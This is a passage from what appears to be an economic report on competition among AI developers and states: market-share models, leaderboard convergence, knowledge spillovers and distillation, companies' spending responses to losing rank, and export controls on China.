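Zhang and colleagues used their estimates to work out what evenly matched rivals should do. Suppose three developers each have 27% of the market, and open models and other alternatives have the remaining 19%. A developer that moves 0.3 standard deviations ahead, or about three and a half months, raises its share to 46%, while one that falls behind by the same amount drops to 14%.

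A developer level with its rivals would have 27% of the market. It would gain 19 percentage points by moving ahead and lose 13 by falling behind, so an even chance of either would give it 30% on average. If its rivals are keeping pace, it therefore does better by jumping ahead, or by saving its money and falling back, than by keeping pace too.

How a lead changes depends on how developers can turn spending into progress. In one version of the model, developers build up capability gradually and rapid increases in spending are expensive. A developer 0.3 standard deviations behind invests almost nothing, while one 0.3 ahead invests enough to keep up with the frontier. This pattern, called increasing dominance, starts with a gap of less than four months.

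In the other version, two developers decide each month whether to release a model at the frontier, for a price that is the same however far behind they are. The lead now changes hands regularly. If a release costs 0.4% to 0.8% of the market's yearly revenue, each developer releases four to six models a year and the lead changes 8 to 12 times. At 4% to 6%, the lead changes only two or three times a year. At 1% to 3%, Zhang and colleagues found no equilibrium in which developers follow predictable plans.

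The second version understates how hard it is for laggards to catch up. A company with too few chips can't reach the frontier for the same price as the leader, and one that is far behind has more to learn. The marketplace's record fits neither version well. First place in weekly revenue changed hands eleven times, but Anthropic always regained it. Its typical frontier model came out one week after a rival's, which suggests that the leader responds quickly to challengers. Since training takes much longer than a week, Anthropic must have responded mostly by timing its releases, so the short gap is weak evidence about investment.

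### Whether laggards improve faster

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, looked for signs that developers catch up with their rivals in users' votes on Arena. They examined 106 occasions when one of twelve developers got a new top-rated model, and compared ratings in eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. When the old model's gap to the best rival was 10 points larger, the new model improved by 4.8 points more. A 10-point gap is small, with the higher-rated model winning about 51% of the votes.

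The calculation compares each developer with its own record in the same category, so it shows that a developer improves more when it is further behind than usual. But it does not directly compare laggards with leaders.

Some of this pattern would appear even if no developer cared about its rank. If a model gets an unluckily low rating, its gap looks too large, and its successor seems to improve a lot because it is unlikely to be as unlucky. This is called regression to the mean. Raman and colleagues corrected for it and also tested how large it could be. They split about 116,000 votes at random into two halves and rated every model on each half, so any "improvement" from one half to the other had to be luck. A gap 10 points larger went with about 1 point of false improvement, much less than 4.8.

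This test would not rule out another kind of regression to the mean. Suppose a developer makes a mistake in training and its new model really is worse at mathematics than usual. The weakness will show in both halves of the votes, and the next model will probably return to the developer's normal standard whatever its rivals do. A further analysis by Raman and colleagues fits this explanation. A weak old model predicted a large improvement, but a strong rival did not predict a better new model. Developers seem to have recovered from their own weak models, with no sign that a rival's success spurred them on. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that laggards try harder, especially since it has no data on spending.

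Raman and colleagues also found that the top of the ranking has become more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the first and tenth models fell by 53%, and the gap between the first and fiftieth fell by 66%. This may be partly because developers released more models, which would put more of them near the top. But the number of developers within 100 points of the leader also more than doubled, so a few companies releasing many models cannot fully explain the change.

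On Zhang and colleagues' scale, which is based on capability tests, the scores of the best quarter of purchased models were still as spread out after May 2025 as before it. Perhaps Arena's voters can no longer tell strong models apart on everyday questions, though their scores on difficult tests still differ. If so, a laggard may catch up in the ranking that most people look at while remaining well behind on the hardest work.

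The two papers also differ on whether laggards are winning customers, although both use data from OpenRouter. Raman and colleagues measured how much text the models processed and found that it had spread across many more developers since January 2025. Zhang and colleagues measured spending and found it about as concentrated in early 2026 as in a market with three equal companies. Many customers apparently use laggards' cheaper models for routine work and the leaders' models for the rest, so laggards can become popular without earning much to fund their next model.

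### What unreleased models could hide

The data in both papers cover only models that companies have put on sale. A company doesn't release every small improvement, because each release costs money for testing, safety work and setting up the service. The capability of its released models therefore rises in jumps even if its research progresses smoothly.

Suppose company A's research is always one month ahead of company B's. Each releases a new model every four months, and B's releases come two months after A's. When B releases a model, it beats A's two-month-old one, and two months later A's next model beats B's. The public lead switches between them every two months, although A is always ahead in research. Some changes at the top of AI rankings may happen this way.

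Public gaps could also understate the real ones. If leaders started to keep their best models to themselves for longer, public gaps would shrink while the real ones grew, particularly if those models were speeding up the leaders' research. Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could detect this, but it wouldn't show up in a ranking.

### How knowledge reaches laggards

Laggards can catch up partly because they don't have to discover everything themselves. They can learn which methods work from published research, and even an unexplained success shows them that a goal is achievable. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it had trained it. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published its weights and training method, which helped other laggards too.

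Researchers who change employers can share knowledge that isn't in published papers, such as which experiments failed and which ideas nobody has tried yet. This can help a laggard catch up with the leader or even overtake it. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it now leads OpenAI on some measures. A company can try to keep its researchers by paying them more, but those who leave will still have this knowledge.

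Open models, which anyone can download and modify, give a laggard a starting point that would otherwise cost a great deal to build. They also compete directly with the leaders, which reduces what anyone can earn by leading. Zhang and colleagues found that the gap between the frontier and the best open model roughly halved between early 2024 and spring 2026, from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations. At the frontier's pace of improvement, the gap shrank from about nine months to four and a half. They estimate that if every company with closed models stopped improving them, open models would take half of each company's share in about 16 months. If the gap narrowed by the same amount again, losing that share would take about eight months.

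A lagging developer can copy much of a leader's result without repeating the research through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's answers. It can do this only after the leader has made its model available. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in January 2025, and US security agencies made similar accusations against Chinese companies in September 2026. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models.

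People disagree about how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation, and both sides have an interest in the answer. The more distillation explains, the stronger the case for tighter American controls and the less credit China's own researchers deserve.

When American companies restrict access to a model, the effect on Chinese developers is one test of whether they catch up mainly through distillation. If distillation is the main cause, they should soon fall further behind, especially in skills that only the restricted model has. If they keep pace, they must be relying mostly on their own research or on other spillovers.

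### How much spillovers save a laggard

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a laggard that starts six months behind. The laggard's progress each month has two parts:

laggard's progress = own research + *δ* × gap

Here *δ* is the share of the gap that spillovers close each month. Suppose the leader advances by 1 unit a month, the laggard's own research adds 0.2, and *δ* is 10%. The gap then settles at 8 units, where spillovers add the other 0.8 units a month. Doubling *δ* would reduce the gap to 4, but no amount of spillover would eliminate it. To overtake the leader, the laggard's own research has to add more each month than the leader advances.

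This may explain why an AI lead can keep fading without disappearing. When the leader makes an unusually large advance, spillovers are larger for a while and the gap shrinks toward its usual size, but it doesn't close.

Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research capacity grows with its square root, so capacity doubles every year. Without spillovers, a laggard that wants to stay six months behind needs the capacity the leader had six months ago. That is 2^(−½), or 0.71, of the leader's current capacity, and it takes half the leader's computing power. With the spillovers in Gan's main example, the laggard needs only 0.13 of the leader's capacity, or 1.7% of its computing power. The computing power figures in the two middle rows below use the same square-root rule.

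| Share of the laggard's initial progress that comes from spillovers | Research capacity it needs, compared with the leader's | Computing power it needs, compared with the leader's | Time it takes to reach a leader that stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.71 | 50% | 6.0 months |
| 41% | 0.42 | 18% | 7.6 months |
| 61% | 0.27 | 7–8% | 9.1 months |
| 81% | 0.13 | 1.7% | 12.0 months |

A laggard that relies on spillovers can keep up cheaply, but it takes longer to catch a leader that stops, because it has less to copy as it gets closer. A leader can therefore pause for longer when its rival mainly copies than when an equally close rival does strong research of its own. The leader can also gain time by guarding its methods. In Gan's main example, halving the rate of spillovers lengthens the possible pause from 12 months to 14.9, while slowing the laggard's own research by a quarter lengthens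 it to 13.5.

Gan inferred the 81%, which nobody has measured, from two judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They were that the laggard is about six months behind and that it would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A value of 81% makes the two judgments consistent. In a simpler version of the model, a starting gap of four months would imply 94%, and a gap of eight months would imply 58%. The example describes a future period in which AI can already automate the engineering work of AI research, so it may not fit today's companies.

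In Gan's main example, spillovers close 10.6% of the gap each month, and in the 41% case they close half that, about 5.3%. Zhang and colleagues measured a rate of 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year, or about 4% to 6% a month. The comparison is rough, but the measured rate matches the 41% case much better. A laggard would then need about 18% of the leader's computing power to stay six months behind, instead of less than 2%.

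This comparison is loose because the measured rate describes leading companies, while the model describes two countries. Some of the measured catching up may also come from rivals' extra research, in which case spillovers are weaker and the laggard needs even more computing power. If 18% is about right, spillovers cut the computing power a laggard needs by almost two-thirds, but only large companies and wealthy states could afford the rest.

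## Do AI companies' spending decisions follow their rank?

An AI company that falls behind can change how much it spends, or keep the same budget and spend it on different things. Since 2022, several companies have changed their priorities within weeks or months of losing ground. Their total spending has also risen, but so has spending at companies that were gaining ground.

### Five companies that were behind

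The last column of the table gives each company's place on the Artificial Analysis index in November 2026, when Anthropic was first.

| Company | What put it behind | First large response | Later place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 | Merged its two main AI laboratories in April 2023 | Third |
| Meta | Its Llama 4 models disappointed in April 2025 | Paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI in June 2025 and hired its head | Below third |
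| OpenAI | Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 | Delayed other products in December 2025 to improve ChatGPT | Second |
| xAI | OpenAI's GPT-5 passed its Grok 4 in August 2025 | Raised $20 billion in January 2026 and joined SpaceX in February | Below third |
| Amazon | Its models had never reached the frontier | Stopped developing most of them in July 2026 to concentrate on one | Below third |

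*The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) recounts how OpenAI, then a small laboratory, overtook Google using the transformer, which Google researchers had designed and published in 2017. Google had shown a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but had not released it to the public. Three weeks after ChatGPT appeared, The New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red" and reassigned several teams. In January 2023 Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced about 12,000 job cuts, so Google was moving people into AI while shrinking overall.

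Alphabet's capital expenditure hardly changed at first, going from $31.5 billion in 2022 to $32.3 billion in 2023, but it rose to $52.5 billion in 2024, according to its annual reports. Some of Google's delay was unavoidable because data centres take a long time to plan and build, but its rivals Meta and Amazon also spent much more in 2024, after spending less in 2023 than in 2022. An experimental Gemini model first took Google to the top of Arena in August 2024, before most of the extra spending could have helped.

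Meta responded mainly by hiring. It released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, and developers soon found that the version Meta had entered on Arena was not the one they could download. Two months later it bought a stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data, and put Scale's head, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new superintelligence laboratory. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. KPRC's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025) attributed Meta's rising costs to infrastructure and "eye-popping" pay for AI experts. Meta also cut about 600 jobs from its AI division in October 2025, so it was replacing people as well as adding them.

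Meta's capital expenditure is weaker evidence that falling behind made it spend more. In January 2025, before it stumbled with Llama 4, Meta planned to spend $60–65 billion that year. By October, it had raised the plan to $70–72 billion, an increase of 14% at the midpoint (Newsday, 2025). Over the same months, Alphabet raised its plan by more, from $75 billion to $91–93 billion, or 23%, even though its models were gaining on OpenAI's.

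Meta released Muse Wonder a year and a half after Llama 4. In *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, Gerut (2026) calls it Meta's first frontier model. Meta said it would help pay for its AI work by moving money out of Reality Labs, its loss-making virtual reality business.

OpenAI reacted fastest. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and within two weeks Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. According to The Wall Street Journal, he told them to make ChatGPT faster and more reliable, and to delay work on advertising and on agents for health and shopping. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Nobody can train a frontier model from scratch in three weeks, so the memo probably affected the release date and final adjustments more than the model itself.

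OpenAI's largest spending commitments do not look like a response to falling behind. Altman put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years on 6 November 2025, twelve days before Gemini 3 came out. In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors it would spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. By October, the figure for the same period was $856 billion, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026), which drew on company filings. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $20 billion at the start of 2026 to about $50 billion in September. The three spending totals may not cover exactly the same things, but the increase during 2026 follows OpenAI's sales more closely than its rank.

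xAI continued to attract money after it fell behind. Its Grok 4 took first place on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2025 and lost it the next month. In January 2026 the company raised $20 billion, $5 billion more than it had sought, and in February Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought it. In March, after most of xAI's co-founders had left, Musk wrote that he was rebuilding it from the foundations up. Few trailing companies have an owner who can put them inside a large, established company, so xAI is a poor guide to how long others would persist.

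### Amazon's cheaper model

Amazon is the best-documented case and the hardest to classify. In June 2026 Peter DeSantis, who runs its work on AI models and chips, admitted that the models "haven't been at the very frontier" for the most demanding work. He hoped Amazon would be among the leaders within a year (Stan, 2026, *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*).

In late July, Amazon cut jobs in its artificial general intelligence division and closed that division's AGI Lab, which was less than two years old. It stopped developing four of its Nova models, including its image and video generators, and moved engineers and computing power to a team building one new flagship model. *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a retreat, while a Chinese report, *算力资源有限，亚马逊砍掉多款自研AI，All in“旗舰大模型”* (李), describes it as a concentrated push for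 the frontier. Both descriptions are fair, since Amazon stopped competing in several areas to compete harder in one.

The flagship, Ergo, came out on 1 December as an open model. Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $3 per million output tokens. The test results Amazon (2026) published with Ergo show how much the gap depends on the task.

| Test | Ergo | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
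| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSWE, a public coding test | 74.2 | 71.3 | 75.2 |
| Amazon's own software engineering tasks | 65.4 | 85.3 | 78.7 |
| Amazon's own very long tasks | 20.5 | 60.1 | 72.6 |

Ergo nearly matches Anthropic's models on the public test but is far behind on very long tasks, as would be expected if small differences in reliability compound over many steps. Amazon may therefore be able to compete for routine work while the leaders keep the customers with the longest and most valuable tasks.

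Analysts mostly read Ergo as a decision to compete on price. In *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026), one analyst said Amazon had decided its strength was "on the cost side", and another said Ergo "doesn't leapfrog anyone". DeSantis himself called Ergo "not quite as good" as the latest closed models, according to *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* (Gillin, 2026).

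But Amazon may have aimed for first place, missed, and then marketed the result on price. It would have made the same announcement if it had never wanted to lead. Some of the evidence suggests that it did aim for first. *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) reports that Amazon began building the "production line" behind Ergo about eleven months earlier and has promised more models from it, which would be odd if the company had given up on the frontier.

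Amazon also has less to gain from leading than most laggards do. It has invested $33 billion in Anthropic and rents computing power to it, so it earns money when Anthropic does well. In the example at the start of the report, overtaking the leader raised the laggard's income from 2 to 8. If the laggard also earned 3 a year from renting computing power to the leader, and lost that income by overtaking it, the gain would fall from 6 to 3.

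None of this made Amazon spend less in total. The week news of the Nova cuts came out, it raised its planned 2026 capital expenditure from $200 billion to $220 billion, more than any of its rivals.

### The laggards that left

These five companies are a misleading sample because they are well known partly for fighting back. Others stopped competing at the frontier with much less publicity. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023 to build a rival to ChatGPT, but in March 2024 Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff, and the remaining company turned to selling AI services to businesses. Adept's leaders moved to Amazon that June, and the company said that continuing to build its own large models would have meant focusing heavily on raising money. In August, Character.AI's founders went to Google, and the company said it would rely more on other developers' models.

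Like Meta and Amazon, all three had talented researchers and were behind, but none had a profitable business to pay for years of catching up. Their departures fit the form of the discouragement effect that Grossman and Shapiro described, in which fixed costs drive out a laggard that would otherwise continue. The people kept working on AI. Adept's former staff formed the core of the AGI Lab that Amazon closed in 2026.

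A few cases like these can show that losing rank sometimes changes a company's plans, since the timing of OpenAI's memo is hard to explain in any other way. But these cases cannot show how often this happens, how large the effect usually is, or what Meta would have spent if Llama 4 had succeeded. To estimate that, someone would have to first list every change of rank and then check what each company did, including when it did nothing. On 28 October 2026, for example, Google took first place on the Artificial Analysis index, and Alphabet left its spending plan for the year unchanged from July.

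The cases do count against the prediction that laggards overtake by choosing methods the leader is not using. If it were right, Meta and Amazon, which have the money, should be placing large bets on unusual methods. Instead, each put more of its resources into large language models, the leaders' method. Meta also lost Yann LeCun, the best-known advocate of an alternative, while it was behind. A possible reason, based on Andrews's model, is that a company with enough money to hire the leaders' researchers and buy the same chips can still afford to learn the standard method. Start-ups have made most of the unusual bets.

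### Leaders and laggards raised their plans together

Capital expenditure gives a broader test. If rank had a strong effect on total spending, companies in different positions should have changed their plans by different amounts. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks the four American companies that spend the most on data centres. The table gives their plans for 2026 in billions of dollars, with percentage changes calculated from the midpoint of each range.

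| Company | January plan | July plan | October plan | Change since January | Third-quarter spending | Growth over a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 | 11% | 51.4 | 114% |
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 | 10% | 78.7 | 118% |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 | 12% | 34.9 | 80% |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 | up to 21% | about 45 | about 30% |

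Microsoft's third-quarter figures are rough because they come from subtracting the other three companies' figures from Fitzgerald's total. Only Alphabet, of the four, had a model in the top three in November. Yet Alphabet, Amazon and Meta raised their spending plans by almost the same percentage, and Amazon's third-quarter spending grew slightly faster than Alphabet's. Rank seems to explain very little of these spending totals.

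Meta's planned spending also rose steadily, with no jump matching a change in its position. Meta raised the plan to $125–145 billion in its statement for the first quarter (2026) and to $130–145 billion in its statement for the second (2026). The next increase came in October, a week after Meta released its first frontier model and presumably improved its position.

Rivalry could affect spending even if rank does not, because companies may match one another's budgets. When Alphabet raised its plan in July, the top of its range passed Amazon's $200 billion, which had been the highest figure. Mark Mahaney, an analyst at Evercore ISI, wrote that this made Amazon and Microsoft more likely to follow, as 李 (2026) reports in *继谷歌财报引发抛售潮后，亚马逊、Meta与微软本周将面临投资者的审慎评估*. Amazon raised its plan eight days later. But earlier that month, several analysts had already predicted that it would, because of the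 cost of memory chips, AI projects and its satellite business, so it would probably have done so anyway.

Higher prices complicate the comparison further. The same Chinese report cites Microsoft's April estimate that higher component prices accounted for $25 billion of a $190 billion spending plan. Without them, the plan would have been $165 billion, so price rises increased it by about 15%. If the other companies faced similar price rises and had not allowed for them in January, their increases of 10–12% since then may have bought no extra computing power. The growth over a full year is much too large for price rises to explain.

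Identical increases would also fit the view that rivals invest most when they are level, if all four companies thought they were close enough to the front. Capital expenditure figures cannot rule that out, but they make it hard to believe that laggards in general are either trying much harder than leaders or giving up.

### Demand, and whose investment it is

Demand for computing power explains spending better than rank does, because a company short of capacity will keep building wherever its own models rank. Google's cloud revenue doubled in the third quarter, and *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) describes strong growth at Microsoft's cloud business too. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. When Microsoft lowered its spending plan by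 $5 billion, it blamed suppliers for delivering capacity late.

Many of these customers are the AI leaders. According to iNews24, Anthropic's long-term contracts and other expected spending total as much as $807 billion, including at least $114.5 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft, and a $161.2 billion lease of equipment from Broadcom. When Amazon, a laggard, builds a data centre for Anthropic, the leader, the cost appears in Amazon's accounts but Anthropic uses the computing power. A cloud company's capital expenditure is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is trying to improve its own models.

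OpenAI and Anthropic are better subjects in this respect, because they buy computing power mainly for their own models and customers. OpenAI has committed $856 billion, only 6% more than Anthropic's $807 billion, although the two figures may cover different periods. One would expect such similar commitments from rivals that are nearly level, but also from two companies whose sales are growing extremely fast. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. There is no sign in these figures that Anthropic has used its lead to spend less, even though it has postponed a training run.

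Meta is the clearest test of whether a laggard will spend without such demand, since it earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. Analysts expected its capital expenditure to almost double in 2026. In January, Meta (2026) told investors that infrastructure would account for most of the growth in its expenses, so its famous pay offers would account for less. Meta may be spending more because it is behind. But better AI also helps it choose which advertisements to show, and its revenue was growing by 26% a year, so it had both a reason to invest and the money to do so. Alphabet planned an even larger increase for 2026, to more than twice the $91 billion it spent in 2025.

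Long contracts will weaken the effect of rank for years to come. At the end of September, Meta had $454.5 billion of commitments that it could not cancel, more than three times its planned capital expenditure for the year. Anthropic has to pay Google and Amazon minimum amounts even if it uses less computing power than it agreed to. If Meta or Anthropic changed rank, it could move its researchers to other projects within weeks, but it would still have to pay for most of the chips.

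### Who suffers when capital becomes expensive

In the autumn of 2026, investors began to question whether AI companies' spending would pay off. AI shares fell, and Subhani (2026) explains in *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising* that borrowing became more expensive. If investors doubt laggards more than leaders, laggards should be the first to lose access to funding and cut their planned spending.

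Investors' first reactions did not follow the companies' rank. Meta reported on 21 October that its free cash flow, the money left after running the business and paying for capital expenditure, had fallen from $10.6 billion a year earlier to minus $2.1 billion. Its shares rose by more than 5% in after-hours trading. A week later, Alphabet reported free cash flow of minus $9 billion, and its shares fell by as much as 13%, a loss of $500 billion in market value. Alphabet had just taken the lead on the Artificial Analysis index, but investors evidently cared more about its cash flow and about revenue that had fallen short of their expectations.

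Laggards did not cut their plans first either. Meta raised the bottom of its spending forecast in October, and Amazon's forecast for 2026 was still $220 billion in early December. This is a weak test, because the companies had already bought or ordered most of the year's equipment when shares fell. Amazon and Alphabet said in October that they would spend considerably more in 2027, but that was before the worst of the sell-off.

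The higher cost of capital will matter more from now on, because the largest companies have nearly used up the cash that previously paid for their data centres. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow over the past year was $62 billion, 70% less than in the year before. Amazon's long-term debt grew by 81% in the first quarter of 2026, to $119 billion, and Alphabet's more than doubled in six months, to $98 billion.

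Even so, a laggard with a profitable business is in a stronger financial position than some of the leaders. Meta's operations brought in $32.8 billion in the third quarter, which covered 94% of its capital expenditure. OpenAI, which ranked well above Meta, expects to spend $278 billion more than it takes in from 2026 to 2030, and has to raise the difference from outside. Anthropic was much closer to covering its costs, with an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of the year, or about 4% of revenue. But its minimum payments would quickly become a problem if its sales stopped growing.

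Expensive capital may therefore hurt OpenAI before it hurts Meta or Amazon. The laggards most at risk are those without a rich parent company, though xAI and World Labs had each found one before the sell-off began. The large companies will publish their spending plans for 2027 early in the new year. If Meta and Amazon cut back while Alphabet does not, rank will look more important than it did in 2026, provided cloud and advertising sales have held up equally well at all three.

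## Do states invest more when they fall behind?

The discouragement effect should be weaker among states that feel threatened by one another, because a state that leaves the race still has to live with whatever its rival does with the technology. A company that falls too far behind can leave and lose only the money it has already spent. Suppose winning is worth 100, competing costs 15 and the laggard has a 10% chance of winning. The company would quit, because it would be paying 15 for a gamble worth 10. But suppose the rival's victory would also do 100 worth of damage to a state's security. The state can then expect −100 if it gives up and −95 if it competes, so it stays in.

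Unlike most companies, states can also forbid the sale of chips or chipmaking machines to a rival, so a state that loses ground may try to slow the other side instead of spending more. States also often misjudge their rank, because much of the relevant information is secret and because the armed forces, agencies and companies that want public money benefit from alarming estimates.

### Sputnik and the Fifth Generation

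On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to America. Congress raised the budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, from about $40 million in 1958 to $134 million in 1959. It also created a space agency, NASA, whose spending reached $5.9 billion in 1966.

Sputnik's effect on total research spending is less clear. Federal spending on research and development had already doubled between 1953 and 1957, from about $3 billion to $6 billion, and it did not double again until 1964. Sputnik clearly changed what the United States spent its research money on, but it may only have sustained a rise in total spending that the Cold War had already started.

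The United States also greatly overestimated how far behind it was. In 1958 its intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1962 at the latest. By September 1961, using satellite photographs, they estimated that it had 10 to 25 launchers, and the true number was probably even lower. John F. Kennedy had campaigned for president on this "missile gap". His administration soon learned that the United States was ahead, but still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

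Japan caused a smaller scare in 1982, when its trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project. The ministry spent about 54 billion yen, or $400 million, over ten years trying to build computers that could reason logically and understand ordinary language. The American military research agency DARPA responded with a plan to spend $1 billion over ten years. Britain's Alvey programme cost £350 million over five years, and the European Community's ESPRIT programme cost about 1.5 billion ecus (the forerunner of the euro). Industry paid part of the cost of both. Together these programmes cost several times as much as the Japanese project that had helped to prompt them.

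The Japanese researchers built machines with many processors working at once, but cheaper general-purpose computers soon overtook them, and the project largely missed its goals in language and reasoning. Its rivals had been responding to the project's announcement. Their fear had some basis, because Japanese companies were then overtaking American ones in memory chips, but the United States still led in AI research.

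In both cases, the United States was ahead or nearly level in the technology as a whole when it raised its spending. These episodes are therefore better evidence that a leader will spend heavily to avoid second place, as the efficiency effect implies, than that states invest more when they are behind.

### What China did after October 2022

China is a better test, because it really was behind in advanced chips in October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of the chips and of the machines that make them. But its government was paying for substitutes long before then, including through a national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, that it set up in 2014. DIGITIMES's *China's Big Fund* gives the country's targets as 40% self-sufficiency in chips by 2020 and 70% by 2025.

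The fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion ($47 billion) in 2024. The second round was 47% larger than the first, and the third was 69% larger than the second, so the controls may have added to a rise that was already under way. The comparison is rough because the United States had restricted sales to the telecoms company Huawei before the second round.

The effort continued in 2026. People's Daily Online's *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026) reports that the government's plan for electronics manufacturing makes chips its top priority and calls for breakthroughs at every stage of production. In June a group led by the memory-chip maker CXMT set up a fund of 3.91 billion yuan ($577 million) for research that short-term venture capital would not finance. A Shanghai local government fund took 20%, according to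 Anadolu Ajansı's *Çinli şirketler, çip sektöründe uzun vadeli yatırım için özel sermaye fonu kurdu*. The insurer China Life was also preparing a $737 million fund, according to Feng's *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation* (2026).

These newer funds are small by the standards of the AI race. The fund that CXMT led is worth about as much as Alphabet spent on capital expenditure per day in the third quarter of 2026. Chinese companies spend much more than these funds. In February 2025, Alibaba alone promised 380 billion yuan over three years for AI and cloud computing, which is more than the third round of the Big Fund.

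The controls may also have changed what Chinese developers work on. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that Chinese research shifted after 2022 towards methods that save computing power. They also counted how often developers copied open language-model projects to build on them. Around major American policy announcements, the weekly rate rose by 0.143 copies per project among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones. This is a correlation, and Chinese policy already favoured open software before the controls. But a country that fears losing access to foreign models has reason to prefer open ones, because nobody can switch them off.

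### Do controls discourage a laggard or push it to build substitutes?

The clearest evidence that export controls push firms to invest more comes from a 2007 rule restricting US sales to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. The US government had listed 77 product categories, then dropped 18. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. The affected firms raised their research spending by 49% and their patent applications by 41%. Their Chinese suppliers more than quadrupled their patent applications related to the restricted products. This comparison is fairer than most, although the government did not choose the 18 categories at random.

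Studies of the Entity List are less encouraging for China. The list names foreign organisations to which American companies may not sell controlled goods without a licence. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2025), in *Technological Decoupling?*, matched listed Chinese firms with similar unlisted ones and found that listing reduced the number and quality of their patents. The loss was smaller for firms that already had many patents and in fields where China was closer to the American frontier, so the firms furthest behind suffered most. Cao and colleagues trace most of the decline to the loss of American research partners. It therefore may not mean that the firms were discouraged, since a firm can try just as hard and achieve less because it has nobody to learn from.

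A firm's research intensity, or research spending relative to its size, can rise simply because the firm shrinks. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* estimates that listing raised firms' research intensity by about 17% in the following year. But Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found no significant change in research spending itself. The listed firms' assets had shrunk. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, estimate that listing cuts a firm's assets by 36% and its revenue by 58%, though it does not usually put the firm out of business. If a firm lost 36% of its assets and kept its research budget unchanged, its research spending relative to assets would rise by 56%.

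Huawei, often cited as a company that fought back, kept raising its research spending after its listing, but more slowly than before. Hayakawa and Yang report that the spending rose from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018, the year before the listing, to 161.5 billion in 2022. That is 12% a year, compared with 19% a year from 2015 to 2018. The increase is still impressive for a company whose sales had suffered badly.

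The two kinds of control probably have different effects because the 2007 rule made particular products scarce, which created a market for Chinese substitutes, while the Entity List cuts off a whole firm and makes Americans wary of working with it. Cao and colleagues also found some evidence of demand for substitutes, since patents rose modestly in fields that supply the sanctioned technologies. Hayakawa and Yang found that the most severely restricted firms received more subsidies, so the state also offsets part of the loss.

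A laggard can spend more and still not catch up. In the earlier example based on Gan's equation, the gap settled at 8 units when spillovers closed 10% of it each month. If controls reduced that share to 8%, the laggard would have to raise its own research by 80%, from 0.2 to 0.36, just to keep the gap at 8. A rise of 49%, as in the study of the 2007 rule, would leave the gap at almost 9. Much of the money also pays for things that the leader already has. Chen's *US sanctions boost China's R&D investment and output in some hi-tech fields* describes a Chinese study of nearly 1,000 companies in which sanctions raised research investment by 53% but also made innovation considerably more expensive. China could still leapfrog if it found a technology in which the leader's experience would be of little use, as in the theory of Brezis and colleagues, but copying Nvidia's chips does not give it such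 a technology.

Export controls can also leave the leader's companies with less to invest. CEPA, a Washington think tank, cites a New York Federal Reserve study which found that controls cut the market value of American firms by $130 billion and reduced their profits and access to bank loans.

### How the United States responded to DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, and President Trump called the model a wake-up call for American industry. The US government responded very differently than it had to Sputnik, although many commentators compared the two events.

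The largest investment announced that month was Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend $500 billion of private money on data centres. They announced it the day after R1 came out, so they must have planned it earlier. In its budget proposal that spring, the administration asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation by more than half, while protecting its AI research. Congress refused most of the cut, but the proposal still contrasts sharply with the response in 1958. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July, was titled "Winning the Race". Arbel and Tokson describe it as mainly calling for fewer barriers and less red tape, on the assumption that companies would do the investing.

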